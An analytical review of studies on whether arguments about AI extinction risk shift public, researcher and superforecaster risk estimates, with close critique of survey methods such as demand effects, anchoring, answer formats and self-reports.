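In the pilot mentioned earlier, Wilson also assigned texts at random, but all four were explanations of AI risk, with no neutral text for comparison. A story about humans gradually losing control produced the largest average increase in self-reported concern, and an explanation of why AI might take its goals too literally produced the smallest. Differences of this size would arise by chance about 18% of the time. A fifth of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have been inclined to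 say the reading had worked.

Better experiments do not seem to be on the way. Economists have registered several trials that give people information about AI, largely about work. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned six short information modules and a control group. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, are studying how people choose what to train for, and Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, are interested in labour markets and inequality. The same methods would work for testing whether arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe change people's risk estimates, but no such trial seems to be in the American Economic Association's registry.

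### Messages that people would act on

Campaigners often want to know which message would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

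Jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. The newer *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026), based on focus groups in July and August 2026, similarly recommends that campaigners start with current problems like jobs and harm to children, then discuss recent incidents of AI misbehaviour, and end with catastrophe.

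These results don't measure how probable people think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 30% but doesn't see how a petition would reduce it would still pick the message about children if they thought a petition could keep chatbots away from them. The scores are also relative, so some theme has to come last even if all six are powerful. The score for existential risk would fall if Trippenbach and colleagues replaced the weaker messages with better ones, even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

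Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public will minimise or reject a warning about extinction. This fits badly with the experiments above, in which ratings of existential risk rose after people saw the Observatory's articles, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's frightening article. But people may accept a warning while taking a survey and then avoid thinking about it, so the theory could still explain why so few of them do anything.

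Trippenbach and colleagues add that members of the AI safety community may be unusually able to engage with reminders of death and still function. They didn't test this, and describe it as a possible subject for research. If it's true, it is a form of selection, because two people could read the same article and raise their estimates equally, but only the one who can bear to keep thinking about it would end up in the field.

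### Fewer people are hearing it for the first time

The Existential Risk Observatory ran its studies when most participants were unfamiliar with the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Since December 2022 it has repeatedly asked Americans on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mention AI, robots or computers without prompting. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, from summer 2026. With about 300 people in each survey, a rise from 24% to 34% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

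The true share of people who have come across the idea must be higher, because somebody who has read a great deal about AI risk but considers nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids more likely would not count as aware. When a commenter raised this objection, the Observatory replied that few people have three other serious extinction worries. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many people evidently recognise the idea when a pollster mentions it. People have also had plenty of chances to come across it, and the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports in *New Video* that one of its videos about superintelligence has passed 10 million views.

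The older results are therefore a poor guide to how much the same articles would move people now. If people's first encounter with the arguments has the largest effect, a study in 2026 should find smaller shifts than Georgiadis did, because many participants would already have heard them. Their starting estimates would reflect the arguments, so smaller shifts would not show that the arguments are weak.

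Prolific's users, however, are not typical Americans. Peter Wildeford warned in a comment on Otto's summary that they are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Concern has grown mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The Observatory's series may therefore exaggerate how fast opinion in the country as a whole is changing.

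Conservatives have presumably heard far more about AI and extinction since 2023, as everyone else has, but as a group they are no more worried. If hearing about the risk were enough to make anyone more concerned, three years of news coverage should have made them more concerned too. Perhaps they heard different things, or heard the warnings from people they distrust. Concern is also a cruder measure than a risk estimate, so their estimates could have risen without changing their answers about concern.

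## How much of a measured shift is a change of belief?

An answer can also rise without any change in the belief behind it. A participant may want to please the researcher, copy a number from the text, or have no settled belief and answer slightly differently the second time. Most shifts measured so far are small enough for such problems to matter. Some of these problems make arguments look more persuasive than they are, but at least one makes them look less so.

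### Guessing what the researcher wants

Demand effects would make the measured shift from an alarming text too large.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large this problem is by hinting to some participants that the researchers wanted a high answer and to others that they wanted a low one. The average answer without any hints should lie between the two groups' averages, as long as the deliberate hints are at least as strong as the accidental ones in an ordinary study. Across 11 classic tasks, the two groups' averages differed by a mean of 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are). They conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

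But the shifts in risk estimates are modest too. Suppose the public's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess but plausible for answers with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Then a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 3 points. That is more than twice the average rise in the main AI Impacts round (1.3 points) and nearly half the rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study (6.8 points). Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation there was around 1, a demand effect of the same size would account for about half of that rise.

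There is also evidence that demand effects in online surveys are close to zero. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This made no difference to the results. Even when Mummolo and Peterson offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, they did not consistently get a demand effect. They conclude that participants have only a limited ability to give researchers what they want. That is less comforting for studies of AI risk, where pleasing the researcher only takes a bigger number. Still, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. (This is the economist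 Alistair Wilson, who has nothing to do with Noah Wilson's pilot.)

*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses the possibility that demand effects look small because online participants barely read what is in front of them. People who skim can't act on the researcher's hint, but they also won't learn much from an argument about AI, so inattention would shrink real effects as well as demand effects. If so, the finding that demand effects are small may not apply to people who listen closely, such as an audience that has chosen to come to a talk.

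Researchers could check for demand effects on risk estimates by giving readers deliberate hints. They would tell a random half of the readers that they expect estimates to rise, and tell the other half the opposite. A placebo like the AI Impacts music text would be an easier check.

### Asking the same question twice

People who have just answered 10% may feel pressure to answer 10% again, even if the argument has persuaded them. This would make the measured shift smaller than the actual change in belief.

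*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) looked for this kind of distortion in six studies. Asking the question both before and after tended to give the same results as asking it only afterwards, but with more precision. A much larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), did find a distortion. In six experiments on 13,163 Americans, asking twice shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval about 12% to 29%).

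One of their experiments resembles the AI studies because it told participants something that might change their minds, that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget. Asking twice made the effect of this fact 39% smaller among participants recruited on Prolific, which the Observatory and Hoes and Gilardi also used. The effect was 26% and 12% smaller in the two other samples.

Losing 20% of the measured shift matters little. Correcting for it increases the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts polls to 1.6 points, which is still tiny. Asking twice also typically halved the standard error, which is about as useful as having four times as many participants, so Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most studies. They also found that the number of other questions asked in between hardly matters, so a very short survey is not a problem in itself.

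However, their experiments compared the effects of different texts or wordings, so a study in which everyone reads the same argument still needs a control group. To measure the pressure people feel to be consistent with their earlier answers, a researcher could ask a random half of each group for its estimates only at the end.

### Numbers in the text

Anchoring can bias a result upward or downward, depending on whether the number in the text is above or below the reader's existing estimate. In the AI Impacts polls, the 5% in the expert-opinion text probably lowered estimates.

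Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, also used a text about expert opinion that gives a figure of at least 5% for extinction or other catastrophic outcomes. Of its 25 readers, 80% said they were more concerned afterwards and none said less, although the same kind of message came last out of eleven in the other study. Wilson's version was longer and mentioned an open letter with more than 1,000 signatories, which may have helped. But Wilson also never asked for a percentage, so readers had no question they could answer with the 5% figure.

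A researcher could test for anchoring by randomly varying the expert estimate that people read. If people shown 20% then give higher estimates than people shown 5%, the figure influenced them, but they may have been sensibly deferring to experts, which is a real change of belief. Using a number with no bearing on AI, such as the percentage of households that own a dog, would distinguish anchoring from deference, because nobody has a good reason to move towards it.

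Testing for anchoring in the AI Impacts data requires comparing readers of the expert-opinion text with people who had similar starting estimates but read something else. Even if the text contained no numbers, readers who started above 5% would tend to come down and those who started below it would tend to go up. People whose first answer was unusually high for them tend to give a lower one next time, and people whose first answer was unusually low tend to give a higher one.

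### The answer box and very small probabilities

The way people enter their answers also affects the measured shift. Sliders exaggerate how many people changed their minds, and ranges can hide or exaggerate changes, as the AI Impacts polls illustrate. Kestin and Soares let their Harvard audience choose between ranges such as 40–60%, whereas respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers typed a number. In a large group, the errors from ranges should partly cancel out in the average, but the measured share of people who changed their minds can still be quite wrong.

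For estimates below 1%, the answer format may affect the measured shift more than the argument does. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for such small risks, because percentages need decimals. But with the "1 in x" format, some people think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A participant who makes this mistake and becomes more worried could change their answer from 1 in 500 to 1 in 700, and the researcher would record a fall in their estimate.

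The most dramatic example is still the survey by Karger's team, in which college graduates answered either 5% or one in 15 million depending on the question's format, a 750,000-fold difference. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee recalled that the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had views already, and on superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even if the format changed superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, it would still make an enormous difference to their risk estimates.

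It isn't clear whether the odds format or the examples of rare events produced the tiny answers. A third commenter proposed a way to find out. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group gives tiny answers, the examples are responsible, and if only the second group does, the format is.

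The main danger for studies of persuasion is that very low estimates are hard to express as percentages. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million will probably enter either 0% or 1%. A move from 0% to 1% adds almost nothing to the group's average, but it raises the odds from zero to about 0.01, an infinite proportional increase. Asking for the estimate in two formats and checking that the answers agree would at least identify people whose numbers are poor measures of what they believe.

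### Unstable answers and counting only the rises

People's estimates of AI risk are often unstable, and so are their answers to more familiar questions. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* looked at 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the same people answered repeatedly in the US General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. Most of the observed change appeared to be short-term or due to measurement error.

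Random changes in people's answers make an average shift less precise but don't bias it, because the rises and falls tend to cancel out. They do inflate a count of the people who changed their minds, especially when a researcher counts rises and ignores falls, as the Observatory did with its percentage question. The table counts only the rises in the AI Impacts polls and in an imaginary poll in which 35% of people change their answers at random.

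| Case | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | "Persuaded" if only rises count | Rises minus falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or placebo alone (main round) | 20% | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Argument followed by objections | 17.5% | 52.5% | 17.5% | −35 points |
| Random changes only (imaginary) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 points |

When only rises in people's estimates were counted as successes, adding objections to the argument barely reduced its success rate, even though three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them once the objections were included. Random changes in estimates produce just as high a success rate as the argument with objections. Counting only rises can never give a negative result, so almost any text will seem to work.

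Counting only the rises may suit a campaigner who wants recruits and doesn't much mind if other people become less worried. But some people would have raised their estimates anyway, so the campaigner should subtract the share who did so in a control group. The Observatory didn't have a control group. In that case, subtracting the falls is a reasonable substitute, although it subtracts too much if the text gave some people a good reason to worry less.

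### A few large jumps

The average has a different weakness, because a few large jumps can dominate it. Some of these jumps are mistakes, such as typing 50 instead of 5. Mistakes will mostly cancel out if people are equally careless both times, but people may well be more careless at the end of a survey. Suppose 2% of participants click at random the second time, so that their answers average 50%. If the group's average was 24% the first time, this adds about half a point to the measured shift, which is more than a third of the 1.3-point shift in the main AI Impacts round.

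Using the median instead reduces the influence of a few people, but it can hide large changes. In the main AI Impacts round, 65% of people didn't change their answer, so the median individual change was zero. It would still have been zero if the other 35% had all become certain of doom. Researchers should therefore count large rises and large falls separately and compare both with a control group. They could also ask anyone who moves by more than, say, 30 points to confirm the new answer and explain it.

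Averaging changes in odds also reduces the influence of extreme jumps. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, and going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies them by about 10. The first change is 89 times as large as the second in percentage points, but only about twice as large on a logarithmic scale, which suits multiplication. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% cannot be placed on that scale, so researchers have to decide how to handle them.

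### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Participants in Wilson's pilot gave no answers before reading, so the 79% who said they were more concerned were judging for themselves how the text had changed their concern. The average time of three minutes covered the whole survey, including the questions and payment details. Wilson considers it definitively established that short explanations can change people's concern.

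Participants could choose from three answers that meant more concerned (slightly, moderately or much), one that meant less concerned, and one that meant no change. Random choices would have been "more concerned" 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3 and got an average of 1.5, while random choices would have averaged 1. Participants clearly did not choose at random, since only 2% said they were less concerned, but the uneven options still gave them a strong hint about which answer was expected.

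People who are asked how their opinion changed often report what their opinion is instead. This is the main problem, and a balanced list would not solve it. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) told survey participants that a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him. But Graham and Coppock also left the accusation out for some randomly chosen participants, and found that it made almost no difference to Democrats' support. Among Republicans, it lowered support by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, although most of them had said it had no effect on them.

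The problem extends well beyond this example. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* found that people's own accounts of how they had changed pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, slightly worse than chance. Letting people state their opinion first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points, presumably because they no longer needed the question about change to express that opinion.

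Many of Wilson's participants may have ticked "more concerned" to express a worry about AI that they already had.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their opinion and then asking what they would have answered if they had not known the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test of this format on concern about COVID after a new variant appeared. With the usual question, 39% said they were more concerned. With the recommended format, the figure was 17%. If Wilson's 79% shrank in the same proportion, it would be 34%. This comparison is very rough, but it shows how much could depend on the wording. The recommended format also gave the wrong direction in 3 of the 20 comparisons.

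Self-reports can also miss real changes. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, 30% of answers changed between the first and second question. In half of these cases the participants said their view had stayed about the same, and in another 11% they named the wrong direction. So some of the 19% who reported no change to Wilson may have changed their view without noticing. Wilson's question is less of a problem for comparing the four texts, since its flaws affected all four groups.

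### A chatbot with a rating scale

Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, describes a chatbot that replies to people's questions and objections about extinction from AI. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing somebody that the risk is real.) A chatbot could be a powerful form of exposure because, unlike an article, it can address a person's particular reason for disagreeing. After a message, users see a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46 out of 10.

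These ratings are hard to interpret. People rated how *helpful* the message was, so someone who found it clear but unconvincing might choose a middle rating. A zero can come from an unmoved sceptic or from someone who already agreed. Samin thinks most of the zeros came from people who were already convinced or belonged to the effective altruism movement, which would make the average too low. But some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, and Samin suspects that the chatbot hadn't really changed their minds.

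A commenter raised the bigger concern that people who rate the chatbot may not be typical of those who use it. For example, if 240 people used it and the 216 who left no rating were all unmoved, the average across all users would be below 0.5. Samin replied that ratings from people who arrived through advertisements had the same median and a noticeably higher average. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on an audience of enthusiasts, but these people had also selected themselves, first by clicking on an advertisement and then by leaving a rating.

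In the comments on the LessWrong version of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, someone who had worked on the Observatory's surveys suggested a better test. Samin could recruit about 300 people on Prolific and ask them to list the most likely causes of human extinction before and after using the chatbot. Samin liked the idea and promised to look into it. The commenter also proposed using the Observatory's scoring rule, so the test would need a control group and a count of the people who ranked AI lower afterwards.

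## Do AI researchers and forecasters move when they meet the arguments?

AI researchers and superforecasters give much lower risk estimates than the AI safety community, so their reactions to the arguments matter more than the public's. They are harder to recruit, and studies of them are small. Some studies gave participants five minutes of reading, and one paid them for up to ten hours a week over two months.

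### Five minutes of reading

Field's survey is the closest thing to a randomised test on AI experts. Each expert spent less than five minutes reading an excerpt. One came from "Of Myths and Moonshine", in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises the worry about machines with slightly wrong goals. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of what might happen in the near future. The third warning, by Bill Joy, is mostly about other technologies, so a reader could find it completely convincing and still have little reason to change their mind about AI.

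After reading the texts, experts agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. Field concluded that the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Readers of Aschenbrenner's scenario and readers of the neutral WIRED article responded similarly.

Only 87 of the 111 experts reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. Suppose that individual changes on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is a guess based on the spread of the first answers. Field would then have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the warnings moved people about 0.6 of a step more than the WIRED article did. If the difference was a quarter of a step, roughly the amount that Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public, Field would have detected it only about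 one time in five. The survey therefore rules out a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

Some of the statements also left little room for opinions to change. Before reading anything, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. Like many respondents to the 2023 researcher survey, they apparently think the problem deserves attention but don't consider the risk very high.

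Field suggests that experts resist changing their views because they hold coherent worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. That may be right, but a five-minute excerpt is a weak test of it. Some readers had specific objections. One objected to forecasts that extend a trend line, saying that the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. A longer text could have answered or conceded this objection.

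### Why familiarity goes with concern

Field also argues that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The evidence is correlational. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (R = −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

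A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation also can't show that learning the concepts makes anyone more concerned. The influence could run the other way, since someone who already thinks AI will remain a tool has little reason to study instrumental convergence.

The safety researchers in the sample could produce most of the correlation by themselves. They made up about 9% of respondents, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. That is a difference of roughly 1.4 standard deviations. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence (an assumption, though a plausible one for people who work on AI safety), the contribution to the correlation would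 be:

0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × (−1.4) ≈ −0.17

Even if familiarity made no difference among the 91% who aren't safety researchers, the correlation for the whole sample would be about −0.17. Reporting the correlation without the safety researchers would be an easy check. A better check would be to teach the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and then compare the two halves' risk estimates.

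In Field's own experiment, reading about the risks had no clear effect, which also counts somewhat against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Unfamiliarity could still be a cause if experts need much more than five minutes to absorb the concepts.

### An hour with an interviewer

Vael Gates gave AI researchers a much larger dose. In February and March 2022 Gates interviewed 97 of them one at a time, for 40 to 60 minutes each, and put two standard arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. Gates then discussed the researchers' reactions with them. (Field later drew the nine statements in the survey from transcripts of 42 of these conversations.)

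An interview like this falls between reading and group discussion. The researcher can raise objections and get answers, as with Samin's chatbot, but there is no group whose members can push one another towards an extreme.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 24 of the 58 researchers who gave an answer (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. Gates warns that a selection effect inflates this figure. If everyone without a recorded answer would have said no, the share would fall to 25%. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Just over half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

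These figures favor the exposure explanation more than those from any other study of AI researchers. ChatGPT can't account for them either, since it came out in late November 2022, after the follow-up emails should have gone out. But Gates did not ask for a risk estimate before and after, and the question about lasting effects was very broad. A researcher could truthfully say yes after only learning that some people work on AI alignment, or after finding the arguments weaker than expected, without having become any more worried.

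The answers are also self-reports, with the problems that Graham and Coppock found. The person asking had just spent an hour explaining the arguments, so some researchers may have said yes out of politeness. Those who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Gates treats the first answer as a useful sign that the conversation had worked. It may be, but politeness could also explain the correlation, because people inclined to please an interviewer in March were probably still inclined to do so in August.

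None of the people who reported taking new actions at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their expectations about when very general AI would arrive predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. Some interviewees said at one point that such AI would never happen and at another that it would, so some apparent persuasion may be people working out their opinions aloud.

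Gates noticed that the interview may have had more effect on people who were new to the subject, though the pattern was hard to make out. Such a pattern would be expected if exposure to the arguments explained the gap in risk estimates.

### The readings that researchers liked

Gates then ran a pilot study with Collin Burns on written material and recorded talks, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 machine learning (ML) researchers, randomly selected from authors at leading conferences, went through eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was.

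"More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first, followed by Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. The two lowest-ranked were Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, both of which are popular among people in effective altruism. Researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

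Gates and Burns conclude that material by machine-learning researchers for machine-learning researchers would work better. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post suggested instead that the researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's posts because there was less in them to disagree with. His posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI could be catastrophic. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on with their career unaffected.

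This objection seems right to me, because a reader might give Carlsmith's talk 3 out of 7 and still raise their estimate from 1% to 5%, or give Steinhardt 7 and not change it at all. Another commenter defended the gentler approach, suggesting it could make researchers more receptive to arguments about extinction months later. A survey taken right after the reading would miss that effect.

The ranking has other weaknesses. Everyone received the material in the same order and could see who had written it, so a low score might reflect the author's reputation or what the reader had just read. Reputation can't fully explain the ranking, since Gates isn't an AI researcher and still came second, but Gates had not yet paid the participants, which may have affected their ratings. The differences between adjacent places are also small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for how much people liked the content and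 Gates 5.4, a gap that a commenter calculated would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

The readings and talks took about three and a half hours, far more exposure than Field's experts had. Asking these researchers for a risk estimate before and after would have provided the missing evidence. When commenters asked how much the material had changed people's minds, Gates replied that there were no data.

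### Four months in a tournament

Forecasters have spent much longer considering the arguments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger's team ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in various risks. They first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, with incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

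The individual stage provides a starting estimate but doesn't test the effect of hearing the other side's case, because people met that case mainly through their teams. The superforecasters did not become much more worried, which suggests that neither the arguments nor their teammates had much effect. If they had become much more worried, it would have been hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

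Critics thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted to being unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped after spending so much time among people who took that for granted. Another participant said that engagement fell as the tournament went on.

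The superforecasters might have had reason to defer to the specialists if the specialists were better at predicting nearer events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later report from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the two groups on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. On one question, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard well before either date. The specialists were closer, but one question is little reason to trust their forecasts about extinction.

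### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these critics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023 between 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

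The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on why AI could transform the world within decades, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", future events that would change their estimates. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on all this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

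The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell slightly, so it isn't clear which way the group moved. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one gave a higher number only to correct a typo. The rise in the median multiplied the odds by 1.2, while reaching the concerned group's final 20% would have required multiplying them by about 250.

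The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The change is smaller when measured in odds. The concerned median started at 333 times the sceptical one and finished at 208 times, which closes only about 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

The fall on the concerned side was probably not due to chance, because six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. If both directions had been equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. But the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six attributed their change to policy or public concern. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, and these three drops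 account for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean.

Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another had come to think that humanity was more likely to survive an AI takeover, so some of the outcomes they feared no longer fell under the question. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which AI permanently takes control but people survive in comfort would not count. This participant's estimate fell, but they may not have become less worried. The last cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared, which is the only reason any of the six gave that sounds like something learned from a debate about the risk itself.

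Yet anyone who looked only at the medians could conclude that talking to sceptics lowered AI safety researchers' estimates by a fifth.

### Did the sceptics understand the case?

Eighty hours of exposure would reveal little about how persuasive the arguments are if the sceptics had misunderstood them, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end to name the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics' summaries largely matched what the concerned group had said about fast progress, the technical difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and commercial pressure to be careless. The concerned group could summarise the sceptics' arguments equally well.

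People can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, just as a student can reproduce a proof without seeing why it works. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary of results and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the study had 22 people and one survey of this kind.

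The sceptics' reasons suggest that they had understood the case but distrusted arguments of that type. They thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that long series of specific events rarely happen. One concerned participant said that both groups list necessary events and multiply their probabilities, but sceptics do this for extinction and get a low probability of extinction, while the concerned do it for survival and get a low probability of survival.

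If four conditions each have a 60% chance of being met, multiplying those chances gives 13%. The risk of extinction is then 13% if extinction requires all four conditions, and 87% if survival requires all four. Another essay on instrumental convergence won't settle whether to list the conditions for extinction or for survival.

The sceptics also gave little weight to theory without demonstrations. They said they would respond to real AI systems that showed dangerous capabilities, but reading can't provide such demonstrations. The concerned group replied that waiting for examples makes little sense if AI will be unlike anything before it.

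### What would have changed their minds

The participants proposed about 250 cruxes and made forecasts for the best of them. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Flint gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 1.1% to 1.3% if it happened. A concerned participant called Riley gave it a 55% chance and would have raised theirs from 30% to 35%. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair of opponents.

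Part of this resistance follows from arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it above 1%, because that possibility alone would justify an estimate above 0.1% now. Anyone with a very low estimate is therefore also predicting that they will probably never be persuaded.

People may not be good at predicting what would persuade them, though. The concerned group often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several of them later lowered their estimates because of policy. Another crux was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about ten minutes on this question, it was one of the most alarming possibilities for the concerned group. When they spent an hour on it, the median concerned participant said such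 events would *lower* their estimate. If an extra 50 minutes of thought can reverse the direction of an expected effect, answers given straight after reading an article also deserve some suspicion.

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become worried. A change of mind among alignment researchers would give the median sceptic no information, but for the concerned group it was one of the most informative events on the list. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers' views as evidence, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. If so, the same essay could have quite different effects depending on whether a superforecaster or an AI safety researcher recommends it.

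### Chosen for disagreeing

The collaboration's results combine the effects of reading the arguments and discussing them. In the same eight weeks, the sceptics read the arguments, questioned experts and debated opponents, and they could also read one another's objections on the forum. Reading might have changed their estimates more without fellow sceptics' replies. But it would be a strange coincidence if reading had greatly raised their estimates and discussion had then lowered them by almost exactly the same amount.

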